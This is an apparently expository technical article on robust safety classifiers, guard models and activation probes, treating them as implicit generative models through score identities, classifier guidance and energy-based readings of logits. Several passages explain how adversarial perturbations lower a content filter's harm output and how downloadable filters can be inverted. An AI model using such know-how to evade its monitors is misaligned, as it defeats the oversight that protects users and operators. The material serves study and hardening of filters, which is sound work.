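# Robust Safety Classifiers as Implicit Generative Models: Consequences for AI Monitors and Content Filters

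## Safety classifiers, robustness and the data score

A safety classifier is a model that outputs the probability that an input, an output or an action is harmful. Companies use these classifiers with chatbots and image generators to block requests or to stop answers part-way. Some users try to get harmful material past them, so developers want the classifiers to be robust, meaning that a small change to the input should not change the decision. Training an image classifier for robustness also makes its gradients resemble the score, a quantity from the theory of generative models that points from any input towards more probable ones. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, drew this comparison between robust image classifiers and diffusion models, a family of image generators. A classifier with such gradients contains information about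 what its classes look like, although nobody trained it to produce examples of them.

*ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, Google, 2025) describes a four-billion-parameter model that takes in an image and a written policy, such as a ban on gratuitous violence, and answers whether the image breaks the policy. Leaving aside two adjustment constants, the filter's output is the probability the model gives to "Yes" divided by the sum of its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the output is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Whoever runs the filter picks the threshold, so this image would fail at a threshold of 0.5 but pass at 0.9.

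Suppose engineers retrain the filter so that faint speckle, too weak for a person to notice, hardly changes the 0.75. (Google's team uses "robust" differently, to mean good performance on borderline generated images.) The retrained filter presumably has to depend on features that survive the speckle, such as shapes and objects, because it can no longer depend on whatever fine texture happened to separate the training images. What must it have learned about violent images, and can somebody with a copy of the filter recover that knowledge as pictures? The second question is practical because anyone can download this model.

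### What the classifiers take in and put out

The 0.75 is an estimate of the posterior p(y|x), the probability of a label y (here, "breaks the policy") given the input x. Most safety classifiers produce an estimate like this, and they differ mainly in what x is.

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, so its input x is text. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompt moderation, which means classifying the user's request, from response moderation, which means classifying the answer given that request. If a user asks how to make a bomb and the model refuses, the prompt is unsafe but the response is safe.

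A monitor is a safety classifier that watches an AI system's outputs, reasoning or internal activations during use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a text monitor built at Anthropic, called an exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first, then the growing answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless when read without the prompt.

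Other monitors read a language model's activations instead of its text. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes while processing each token (a word or a piece of one), and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. In the formula that Cunningham's team gives, the simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through the sigmoid function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 1.1 becomes 0.75. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) read activations from a layer in the middle of the model and raise an alarm when their output exceeds a threshold. Google has since put such probes into Gemini. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues,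 2026) has about 350,000 trainable parameters and gives a new output at every token, with a running memory of the earlier ones. Alfano's team calls that output a "harm score", but statisticians use "score" for something different, defined below, so a filter's number is called its "output" or "probability" from here on.

### Small changes to the input

A computer represents a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. The input gradient is a list of the same length. Each entry gives the rate at which the classifier's output changes as the corresponding number in the image increases and the others stay fixed.

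Many tiny slopes can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose the slopes have an average size of 0.0005, and somebody shifts every number in the image by 0.004, about one brightness step in an ordinary image file, always in the direction that lowers the output. The output falls by roughly 150,528 × 0.0005 × 0.004, or 0.30, so the violent image drops from 0.75 to 0.45 while looking the same to a person. The altered image is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and deliberately to make a classifier err. The problem is older than deep learning, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces it to work on linear spam filters in 2004 and earlier.

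A claim that a filter withstands slight changes to an image needs a measure of how large a change is. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) covers a real filter that researchers tried to harden, a detector of explicit images. One of the paper's tests lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps out of 255. The same filter can be more or less robust under a different measure, such as the straight-line distance between two images.

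Two defences are common in the literature. In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples against the model as it learns and add them to the training data with their correct labels. The speckled image that passed at 0.45 goes back in with the label "breaks the policy", the model updates, and the search for a new speckle starts again. Randomized smoothing works on a classifier that is already trained. The operator makes, say, 1,000 copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them, and takes the majority result. If the classifier flags 940 copies, the image fails. A small deliberate change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the share that is flagged cannot change abruptly. For some images, this gives a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will flip the result.

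This picture fits text badly because text is discrete. For example, no word lies 0.4 per cent of the way from "kill" to "kiss". NIST lists this discreteness among the main obstacles to applying the idea to language. A language model converts tokens into vectors, and one can take gradients with respect to these, but a point between two token vectors need not correspond to any text. A probe's input, the model's activations, is already continuous, but a user can change the activations only by changing the words.

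### Density and score

A probability density p(x) assigns each possible input a number that is larger where data are more common. For photographs, almost all the density is in a tiny part of the space, and an image made of 150,528 random numbers looks like static. Researchers usually assume that real images lie near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

The score is the gradient of log p(x) with respect to x. Like the input gradient, it has as many entries as the input, and it points in the direction in which the data become more probable fastest. Using the logarithm makes it possible to compute the exact score without knowing the density. Many models give only an energy E(x), which is lower for more probable inputs and determines log p(x) up to an unknown constant. That constant does not depend on x, so its gradient is zero.

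This definition fails when the data lie on a thin manifold, because the density is zero everywhere else and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that adding Gaussian noise of a given size spreads the data over the whole space, so the resulting noise-smoothed distribution has a score at every point. With little noise, this score nearly equals the score of the clean data, where that exists. Heavy noise blurs separate clusters into one, and the score then mostly points towards the overall average.

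### Denoising

An estimate of the score looks out of reach, since nobody can write down the density of photographs. Tweedie's formula offers a way round:

score = (denoised input − noisy input) / noise variance

The "denoised input" is the average of all clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how plausible each is. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) gives the formula in rearranged form, with the denoised input equal to the noisy input plus the variance times the score.

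If we knew the clean input x behind a noisy input z, the density of z would be a bell curve centred on x, and the gradient of its logarithm would be (x − z) / variance of the noise. When x is unknown, differentiating the noise-smoothed density shows that its score is the average of this expression over the plausible values of x. This average has the same form, with x replaced by the denoised input.

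For example, suppose a pixel's clean brightness is either 0 or 10, equally often, and the camera adds noise with variance 4. If the camera reads 7, a clean value of 10 is about 148 times as likely as 0, so the denoised value is 9.93 and the score is (9.93 − 7) / 4 = 0.73. The positive score means that slightly brighter readings are more common. At a reading of 12 the score is −0.5, which means that slightly darker readings are more common. The score is zero at exactly 5, the least common reading between the two clusters, so a score of zero does not by itself show that an input is typical.

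The formula lets a network learn a score that would be intractable to compute directly. The network is given clean images with added noise and trained to predict (clean − noisy) / variance from the noisy image alone. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of this target over the plausible clean images, which equals the score of the noise-smoothed distribution. Training requires no labels or density calculations.

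### From score to samples

Whoever has the score can generate data. The basic recipe, which Lai and colleagues set out under its usual name of Langevin dynamics, starts from an arbitrary point and repeats one update:

new x = x + η × score(x) + √(2η) × fresh random noise

Here η is a small step size and the fresh noise has variance 1. For the pixel at 7 and a step size of 0.1, the score raises the pixel's value by 0.07, and the noise adds a random change with a standard deviation of 0.45. Without the noise, the pixel would climb to the nearest peak and stop, so every run that began on the same side of the valley would end in the same place. The noise keeps the pixel moving, and over many small steps the share of time it spends in each region roughly matches the share of the data found there.

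In practice, sampling can take far too many steps. A pixel that starts near 10 has to cross the valley at 5 by chance before it produces a dark sample, and Lai's team notes that such crossings become very slow when the data form isolated clusters in many dimensions. Diffusion models avoid much of this problem by starting with heavy noise, which fills the valleys, and reducing it in stages. A robust classifier might be expected to provide at most an approximate score at a single noise level, which doesn't allow this staged approach.

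### Discriminative and generative classifiers

A posterior is not a density, and Bayes' rule spells out how the two relate:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x)

The term p(x|y) is the density of inputs that carry label y, p(y) is how common the label is, and p(x) is how common the input is overall. A discriminative classifier estimates the left-hand side directly, as nearly all the filters above do. A generative classifier models p(x|y) for every label and compares how probable the input is under each. If those modeled densities were exact, the classifier would be Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other classifier could have a lower expected error rate.

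The difference appears on unusual inputs. Suppose the noisy pixel is labelled "dark" or "bright". At a reading of 7, the posterior for "bright" is 0.993. At a reading of 30, it is 1 to more than twenty decimal places, even though 30 is ten standard deviations above the bright cluster and would practically never occur. p(x) is tiny there, but it divides both labels' joint probabilities equally, so it cancels when they are compared. A discriminative classifier therefore doesn't need to represent p(x). The generative image classifiers in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) compute the probability of the input as they classify it, so they can refuse to classify inputs that are too improbable.

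Lek and colleagues built a text guard on the same principle. It estimates the log-probability of a prompt given that it is unsafe and given that it is safe, then subtracts the second from the first. If both labels are equally common, the sigmoid of that difference is the posterior probability that the prompt is unsafe. Log-probabilities of −120.0 (unsafe) and −121.1 (safe) give 0.75, and so do −500.0 and −501.1. Training on the difference alone would therefore allow the model to assign very low probabilities to all text, so they add a second training term that rewards a high probability under the correct label.

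A discriminative classifier contains a density ratio. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016) show in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* that an accurate posterior yields p(x|harmful) / p(x|harmless). If the labels are equally common, an output of 0.75 means that the input is three times as probable among harmful examples as among harmless ones. Multiplying both densities by the same factor doesn't change the output. Any method that uses such a classifier to infer what harmful content looks like must therefore start from relative information. The ratio is also why *Classification-denoising networks* (2024) can interpret adversarial gradients as a difference of denoisers, which by Tweedie's formula amounts to a difference of scores.

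Here, an "implicit generative model" is a classifier whose gradients carry usable information about what its classes look like, though it was not trained to generate. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan use the term in an older, nearly opposite sense, for a sampler that turns random numbers into data but has no usable density, such as the generator in a generative adversarial network.

### Consequences and access

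If robust safety classifiers are implicit generative models in this sense, they might be harder to fool, easier to invert, or prone to new errors. Any of these can be true without the others, and the first two depend on what an outsider can access. White-box access means having the model's weights and being able to compute its gradients, while black-box access means seeing only its answers, which may be probabilities or just decisions. NIST's definition of a white-box attacker also includes access to the training data, but the term doesn't require that here, because an inversion attacker may be trying to recover that data. Access can also be partial. The CLIP paper distinguishes an attacker who knows only the detector's large image encoder from one who also has the small classifier on top.

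A filter is harder to fool if lowering its harm score requires changes that a person would notice or that remove the harmful content. White-box access is the hardest test because the attacker can follow the gradient directly. Black-box attackers must either estimate a direction from repeated queries, which an operator can limit, or take one from another model.

Model inversion follows the gradient in the opposite direction, raising the output to reconstruct inputs typical of a class or of the training data. It is most direct when the attacker has the weights, as with a downloadable filter like ShieldGemma 2 but not with a probe inside Gemini, whose weights and activations stay with Google. Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given example was in a model's training data, can work from the model's outputs alone.

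Robust and generative classifiers can make new errors even when no one is attacking them. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cybersecurity prompts closely resemble common defensive ones. This suggests that a text filter made insensitive to small changes could fail to tell them apart. A generative classifier that rejects improbable inputs could also reject harmless messages in a rare dialect, because those are improbable too.

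## Why a classifier trained on noisy inputs learns differences between scores

Engineers can make an image filter ignore speckle by training it on noisy images. They add Gaussian noise to each labelled image and train the filter to predict the original label. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the filter gives to the correct label. The average loss is lowest when the filter's output for each noisy image equals the true frequency of the label among all noisy images identical to it. The ideal filter therefore outputs the posterior p(y|x), where x now stands for the noisy image, and the gradient of that posterior has an exact relation to the score.

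### The identity

Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule turns the product into a sum:

log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x)

The next step is to take the gradient with respect to x, written ∇. The frequency of the label, p(y), is the same for every input, so its gradient is zero. That leaves:

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − ∇ log p(x)

On the right, ∇ log p(x|y) is the score of noisy inputs with label y, and ∇ log p(x) is the score of all noisy inputs. The classifier learns only the difference between them. Bayes' rule also holds without noise, but noise ensures that both scores exist everywhere.

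For example, suppose each input is a single number with one of two equally common labels, "+" and "−". The clean inputs form a bell curve around +1 for "+" and around −1 for "−", each with variance 0.25. Noise of variance 0.75 widens both curves to a variance of 1. The score of a bell curve is (mean − x) / variance, so at x = 0.5 it is 0.5 for "+" inputs and −1.5 for "−" inputs. The "+" curve is about 2.7 times as high as the "−" curve there, which makes p(+|x) about 0.73 and p(−|x) about 0.27. The score of all inputs together is the average of the class scores weighted by these probabilities, which is 0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × (−1.5) = −0.04. The right-hand side of the identity is therefore 0.5 − (−0.04) = 0.54.

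The left-hand side can be worked out separately. Here p(+|x) is the sigmoid of 2x, and the logarithm of that function has slope 2 × (1 − 0.73), which is also 0.54. The same calculation without noise gives quite different numbers:

| At x = 0.5 | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "+" inputs | 2 | 0.5 |
| Score of "−" inputs | −6 | −1.5 |
| Posterior probability of "+" | 0.98 | 0.73 |
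| Score of all inputs | 1.86 | −0.04 |
| Gradient of the log-posterior of "+" | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Gradient of the log-odds | 8 | 2 |

The log-odds are the logarithm of p(+|x) / p(−|x). p(x) cancels in this ratio, so the gradient of the log-odds is the "+" score minus the "−" score. With two labels, the gradients of the output p(+|x), of its logarithm and of the log-odds point in the same direction and differ only in length.

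Noise cuts the slope of the log-odds from 8 to 2, so a small change to the input changes the log-odds by only a quarter as much. However, the boundary between the labels stays at 0. With or without noise, an input at 0.5 has to move by 0.5 before "−" becomes the more probable label, so a gentler slope does not by itself make a classifier harder to fool.

Applying Tweedie's formula to both scores gives the identity a second form, in which the noisy input drops out:

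∇ log p(y|x) = (denoised input given label y − denoised input) / noise variance

For a reading of 0.5, the best estimate of the clean value is 0.875 if the label is known to be "+" and 0.472 if the label is unknown. The difference divided by the noise variance, 0.75, is again 0.54. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) uses this form to limit the size of the ideal gradient, since both estimates must lie within the range of the data. If a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, two estimates of it differ by at most 1, so the slope at that pixel cannot exceed 1 / noise variance, a limit that falls as noise increases.

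### Features that cancel

Suppose each input also has a second number, unrelated to the label. After noise, it follows a bell curve around 0 with variance 1, independently of the first number. If it equals 3, its score is −3 among "+" inputs and −3 among all inputs, so the identity gives −3 − (−3) = 0. The difference is still 0 at 300, although no real input would have such a value. The classifier therefore contains no information about which values of the second number are normal.

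Climbing the classifier's gradient to build a typical "+" input would leave the second number unchanged, and the first number would not settle at +1. At x = 3, the score of "+" inputs is −2, which points back towards the cluster, but the classifier's gradient is about +0.005, which points away from it.

A feature can fail to cancel even if it has the same overall distribution under both labels. If the two numbers have a correlation of 0.5 within each label, the log-odds become 2.67 times the first number minus 1.33 times the second. The second number is now useful because it helps predict part of the random variation in the first. A feature cancels only if the label gives no further information about it once the rest of the input is known.

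A noise-trained filter for violent images would presumably learn little about features that violent and harmless pictures share, such as ordinary lighting or skin texture. Which information cancels would also depend on the harmless examples its developers chose. If these were all landscapes, the presence of people would separate the labels, and the gradient would contain information about human figures. If they were sports photographs, much of that information would cancel.

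### Training on noise and averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing averages a finished classifier f over noise, so its output at x is the mean of f(x + noise). *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives separate formulas for the loss used in noise training and the loss of this averaged output. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy of an input and 0.1 on another. Noise training computes a loss for each copy, and the average of the two is 1.20. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.5, which has a loss of only 0.69.

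A noise-trained classifier estimates the label of the clean input behind a noisy reading. Like randomized smoothing, it averages the answers for clean inputs. Smoothing weights each answer only by the noise, while the classifier also weights it by how common the clean input is. The two averages would agree if all clean inputs were equally common, which is never true of real data.

The gap can be large when one label is rare. If "+" makes up one input in 100 in the single-number example, a clean input of 1 is "+" with probability 0.97. Averaging the ideal noise-free classifier over noise around 1 gives about 0.68, but the ideal noise-trained classifier outputs only 0.07 for a noisy input of 1. This is because "−" inputs are 99 times as common, and noise moves enough of them up to 1 to outnumber the "+" inputs there. Harmful inputs are usually rare too, so the same gap could appear in a safety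 classifier.

The formula for the averaged classifier's gradient includes f and the noise but not the density of the data, so the identity doesn't apply to that classifier in general. It does apply to the base classifier f if f was trained on noisy inputs. Such training is common because a classifier that has only seen clean images may fail on noisy copies. The image experiments in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) used the same noise level for training and averaging. Mismatched levels lowered the share of images with a correct and guaranteed decision, and too little training noise seemed to do more damage than too much.

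However, Pal and Sulam (2023) prove in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* that noise training can't be expected to help the averaged classifier without stronger assumptions about the data, and they describe distributions for which it does help. So if a developer reports only that a filter uses randomized smoothing, we can't tell whether its gradients are related to scores.

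### When a trained classifier has the right gradient

The identity holds for an ideal classifier, but a real one only approximates the posterior. Its gradient can differ greatly from the posterior's gradient even when its outputs are close to the posterior for every input.

Sahu's team built an example with 50-dimensional Gaussian inputs. The true probability of label 1 depends only on the first coordinate and ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. Their flawed classifier multiplies this probability by 1 + sin(n × first coordinate) / n wherever the true probability is below 0.7. As n increases, the waves in the sine term get smaller but closer together, so their steepest slope stays at about 1.

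The label error here is the KL divergence, which is the extra cross-entropy loss a classifier incurs by not outputting the true probabilities. As n went from 10 to 1,000, the KL divergence fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.343. At n = 1,000, the ripple changes a probability of 0.5 by at most 0.0005. But the true slope of the log-probability there is 0.6, and the ripple adds anything from −1 to +1 to that slope, so the gradient can reverse direction within a distance of about 0.003. With a ripple of height 1/√n instead, the KL divergence fell from about 0.02 to 0.002 while the gradient error rose from about 4 to 300. Someone who checked only the classifier's accuracy or loss would conclude that it was getting better as n grew.

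Smoothness rules out such ripples. Sahu and colleagues prove that if the KL divergence is at most ε², and the classifier meets limits on slope and curvature that the true posterior also meets, then:

mean squared gradient error ≤ constant × ε × (d + logarithmic terms) / (noise variance × label frequency)

Here d is the number of dimensions. The proof uses integration by parts to rewrite the average squared slope of the error as an average of the error itself, multiplied by terms for slope and curvature. The small KL divergence keeps the error small on average, and the smoothness conditions limit the other terms. The average squared slope is therefore small too, because a function that stays close to zero and cannot bend sharply cannot become steep.

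Reducing the KL divergence by a factor of 100 reduces ε by a factor of 10, and the bound on the squared error by about the same factor. The bound on the typical error, which is the square root of this, shrinks only about threefold. No better rate in ε is possible under these conditions. The proof uses an example in which the label is a coin flip unrelated to the input, so the true gradient is zero, but the classifier's log-odds have a ripple of height 2ε and width proportional to √ε. The ripple's curvature stays bounded as ε shrinks, and the KL divergence is of order ε². The squared error is the ripple's squared slope, which is of order ε, the same order as the bound.

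The label frequency in the denominator is a problem for safety classifiers when harmful inputs are rare. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, the bound for the harmful label is 500 times as large as for a label that covers half the data, all else equal. The theorem also requires ε to be no more than about 0.7 times the label frequency, which here means a KL divergence below 0.0000005. Developers can avoid this by training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. In the ideal case, this doesn't change the gradient of the log-odds, because the label frequencies only add a constant to the log-odds.

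The error is also an average over noisy inputs with the label in question, so a small error doesn't guarantee accuracy at any particular input, or at inputs far from all the data.

Sahu and colleagues doubt that typical deep networks meet all the theorem's conditions, because it requires very steep slopes and strong curvature to be rare, which may not be true of these networks. The requirement does hold for simple parametric families. In a test with a fitted mixture of two 50-dimensional bell curves, the KL divergence and the gradient error fell together as the training set grew from 200 to 5,000 examples. The theorem therefore identifies a property to look for in a deep image filter but does not establish that the filter has it.

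There is evidence that ordinary training can improve a network's probabilities while making its gradients worse. In *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on noisy points from two interlocking crescents, a toy dataset whose exact gradient they could compute. With cross-entropy alone, the gradient error averaged about 0.19 and rose during training while the cross-entropy fell.

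To remedy this, they trained the classifier's gradient directly. They added it to the output of a separate score model and penalized any difference between the sum and (clean − noisy) / variance, the same target used to train denoising networks. This reduced the error to about 0.05. They also kept the cross-entropy loss, because training on the gradient alone was unstable on real images.

### Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier

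The most direct practical use of the identity is in image generation. Moving the score of all inputs to the other side gives:

score of inputs with label y = score of all inputs + ∇ log p(y|x)

A diffusion model trained without labels estimates the score of the distribution of all images. The gradient of a classifier trained on noisy images estimates the difference between that score and the score of a chosen class. Adding the two gives the score of the class, which can be used to generate images of that class without retraining the diffusion model. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) applied this method, called classifier guidance, to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

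At each step of generation, the diffusion model predicts the mean and variance of a slightly less noisy image. The classifier, which also receives the current noise level, computes the gradient of the log-probability of the wanted class. The sampler multiplies this gradient by the variance and by a scale factor, adds the result to the mean, and draws the next image around the shifted mean. In the single-number example, the diffusion model would contribute −0.04 at x = 0.5 and the classifier 0.54, which add up to 0.5, the score of "+" inputs. For the second, unrelated number, the whole score would come from the diffusion model.

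The identity implies a scale factor of 1, but that setting worked badly in practice. Dhariwal and Nichol judged image quality mainly by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match better. Guidance at a scale of 1 raised their unconditional model's FID from 26.2 to 33.0. The classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50% for these images, but they did not look like that class to a human viewer. At a scale of 10, the classifier's probabilities rose to nearly 100%, the images matched the class, and the FID fell to 12.0.

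Multiplying the gradient by 10 is equivalent to replacing p(y|x) with its tenth power. If the classifier assigns one image twice as high a probability of showing a corgi as another, the sampler then favours it by a factor of 1,024. This makes the generated images more typical and less varied. Recall, which is roughly the share of real images that resemble something the model generates, fell from 0.63 without guidance to 0.44 with it.

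Exact scores and gradients would not need scaling up, so the poor result at a scale of 1 suggests that at least one of the estimates was wrong. Scaling up doesn't correct the error. On the crescents, Chao and colleagues found that scaling increased the average gradient error from about 0.19 to about 2.7. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, scaling worsened the FID of ordinary guidance from 4.10 to 12.48, while their classifier with directly trained gradients reached 2.25.

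Smoothness seems to matter for real networks too. Sahu's team trained two classifiers on noisy handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The networks differed only in their activation functions, the nonlinear functions applied between layers, which were smooth in one network and had kinks in the other. Their accuracies were 86.7% and 86.1%, and their losses were almost identical, but the smooth network had smaller gradients and less curvature. When each network guided a diffusion model, a separate classifier recognized the requested digit more often in the images guided by the smooth network. This is a single comparison on simple images, but it agrees with the theory that two filters that perform equally well on a test set can have gradients of very different quality.

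The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls the classifier's contribution to guidance the "adversarial gradient". The name fits because an attacker who makes adversarial examples follows the same kind of gradient. But Dhariwal and Nichol could increase the gradient's scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples. This may be because their classifiers had trained on noisy images and the diffusion model kept pulling each image back towards plausible photographs.

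In guidance, the diffusion model supplies everything that the classes share, including what makes an image look like a photograph, and the classifier only selects among the possibilities. Good guided images therefore don't show that the classifier could have produced them alone. Dhariwal and Nichol take the success of guidance as evidence that a classifier's gradients can yield powerful generative models, but the identity supports a narrower reading.

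The identity also makes it possible to guide a diffusion model without a separate classifier. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) describes training the model both with and without labels and mixing its two score estimates. The difference between them replaces ∇ log p(y|x). One motive for the method was that guidance classifiers have to be trained on noisy data, which generally prevents people from using an existing one.

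### Classifiers trained without noise

Most existing classifiers were never trained on heavily noisy images, and their gradients on such images are poor. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small image network to label faces as female or not. They trained one copy only on clean photographs and the other on photographs with the same noise that the diffusion model uses. As they added noise to the test images, the clean-trained copy's accuracy fell to chance within the first 100 of the diffusion model's 400 noise steps.

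They then compared the gradients for the same face at two neighbouring noise levels. The clean-trained network's gradient changed far more between these nearly identical images than the noise-trained network's did. Training on clean images doesn't constrain a network's gradients at noisy ones, so there is little reason to expect those gradients to point in a useful direction. When the team used the clean-trained network's gradients for guidance, the gradients pushed the images so far off course that the diffusion model could not recover and produced no usable samples.

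The team fixed this with two additions. They had the diffusion model estimate the clean image at each step and gave that estimate to the classifier, which restored high accuracy and made the gradients steadier. They also averaged the gradients over many steps. With both changes, the generated faces matched real female faces even better than those from the noise-trained classifier. A classifier trained without noise can therefore still have useful information about its classes, but extracting that information requires a separate model of the data.

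Gradients can also vanish as the classifier becomes certain, because with two labels the gradient of log p(y|x) equals 1 − p(y|x) times the difference between the class scores. The table above shows a mild case, in which the noise-free classifier has the steeper log-odds but its log-posterior has a gradient of only 0.14 because it already gives the label a probability of 98%. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic, 2025) reports the same problem with ImageNet classifiers. For the quarter of generated images with the highest classifier confidence, that confidence was near-perfect through most of the process, so guidance had little effect. Fine-tuning the classifier so that its confidence better matched its accuracy improved the FID by only about 3%. The log-odds can still have a clear slope when the output is practically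 1, so a vanishing gradient doesn't mean that the classifier has no information.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) combines noise training with adversarial training in an ImageNet classifier that receives the noise level, as guidance classifiers usually do. This classifier produced a better FID than the ordinary guidance classifier, and human raters clearly preferred its images. The identity does not directly explain this improvement, because an adversary picks the worst change for each input instead of drawing one at random. The classifier that does best under attack is therefore generally not the posterior for any fixed noise. Adversarial training may improve guidance by penalizing small, steep fluctuations in the classifier's output, which distort its gradient but barely affect the loss on noisy images.

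## Reading a classifier's outputs as an energy function

A classifier trained on noisy inputs learns differences between scores, and p(x), the density of all inputs, cancels out of its probabilities. However, the network's last layer produces one unrestricted number per label, called a logit, and converting the logits to probabilities discards some of their information. *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) proposed using this discarded information to represent p(x).

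### From logits to energies

The usual conversion, called softmax, takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total:

p(y|x) = exp(logit of y) / sum of exp(logit) over all labels

Suppose an image filter outputs a logit of 1.1 for "breaks the policy" and 0 for "acceptable". The exponentials are 3.0 and 1, so the probability of a violation is 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75.

Grathwohl and colleagues treat each exponential as an unnormalized joint density of the input and the label. In other words, p(x, y) is exp(logit of y) divided by an unknown constant Z, which is the same for every input. Adding up the labels gives the density of the input alone, and its energy is:

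E(x) = −log(sum of exp(logit) over all labels)

For the filter above, this energy is −log 4.0 = −1.39. The joint energy of an input and a label, E(x, y), is minus that label's logit. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the softmax, so this reading doesn't change the classifier's outputs.

If these energies were correct, the gradient of a label's logit would be the full score of inputs with that label. Langevin dynamics could then use it to generate samples, without a diffusion model to supply what the classes share. The paper describes "a generative model hidden within every standard discriminative model", but an ordinary classifier can have almost any energy function.

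### Identical answers, different energies

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor. The number can differ from one input to the next. Grathwohl et al. describe this as an extra degree of freedom, which their method uses to represent the density of the inputs.

The single-number example with labels "+" and "−" shows how much this freedom matters. After noise, the two labels follow bell curves around +1 and −1 with variance 1, and the log-odds are 2x. Both networks below have exactly these log-odds:

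| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "+" | −(x − 1)² / 2 | x |
| Logit of "−" | −(x + 1)² / 2 | −x |
| Posterior probability of "+" at 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Posterior probability of "+" at 3 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Energy at 0.5 | −0.19 | −0.81 |
| Energy at 3 | 2.00 | −3.00 |
| Energy at 30 | 420.5 | −30 |
| Slope of the "+" logit at 3 | −2 | 1 |

Network A has the correct energy. The slope of its "+" logit at 3 is −2, which is the true score of "+" inputs there. Network B is network A with (x² + 1) / 2 added to both logits. Its energy keeps falling as x moves away from 0, which implies that an input of 30 is far more probable than 0.5, although almost no inputs are that large. The exponentials of its logits also have an infinite integral over x, so no constant Z could turn them into a density.

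Fitting a straight line to the log-odds would naturally produce logits like Network B's, so the example is not contrived. The two networks would have the same accuracy and cross-entropy on any inputs, whether clean, noisy or adversarial, because both measures depend only on the probabilities. One could even replace every logit with the logarithm of its label's probability, and the energy would then be 0 for every input because the exponentials would add up to 1.

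Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, trace the difference to the normalizer, the quantity that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A joint model divides by one constant for all inputs and labels, while a classifier divides by a sum over labels that it recomputes for each input. E(x) is the negative logarithm of that sum, and ordinary training doesn't require it to reflect how common the input is.

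The problem is worse for a yes/no filter that has a single logit, with the other label's logit fixed at 0. If p is the filter's output, its energy is log(1 − p), so an output of 0.75 always means an energy of −1.39. The energy contains no information beyond the output, and the inputs the filter rates most harmful would count as the most probable. This follows from algebra alone, so it applies whether the input is an image, a text or a list of activations.

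### Training the energy as well

For the energy to be meaningful, the training objective needs a term that changes when all the logits for an input shift together. Grathwohl et al. maximize log p(x, y), which equals log p(y|x) + log p(x). Maximizing the first term is ordinary cross-entropy training. The second term is harder to maximize because it includes the normalizing constant Z, which is intractable.

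Lowering the energy of real images makes them more probable only if the energy of other images doesn't fall equally. The gradient of log p(x) with respect to the network's weights therefore has two parts. One lowers the energy of real images, and the other raises the energy of images drawn from the model's current distribution. If the model produces too many images of some kind, training raises their energy until the model no longer overproduces them. Once the model's distribution matches the data, the two parts cancel on average.

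Drawing images from the model requires Langevin dynamics, which is slow, so Grathwohl and colleagues kept a buffer of 10,000 partly finished samples. For each training step they took some of these, replaced about 5% of them with random static, moved them downhill in energy for 20 steps, and put them back. At their step size, correct Langevin dynamics needs noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which would swamp images whose values run from −1 to 1, so they used 0.01 instead. The samples are therefore not faithful draws from the model's density. Dai and Du note that an energy trained with short sampling runs from noise may be inaccurate as a density, even though the energy and its sampler together form a valid generator. Good samples from such a model are therefore only weak evidence that the energy itself is accurate.

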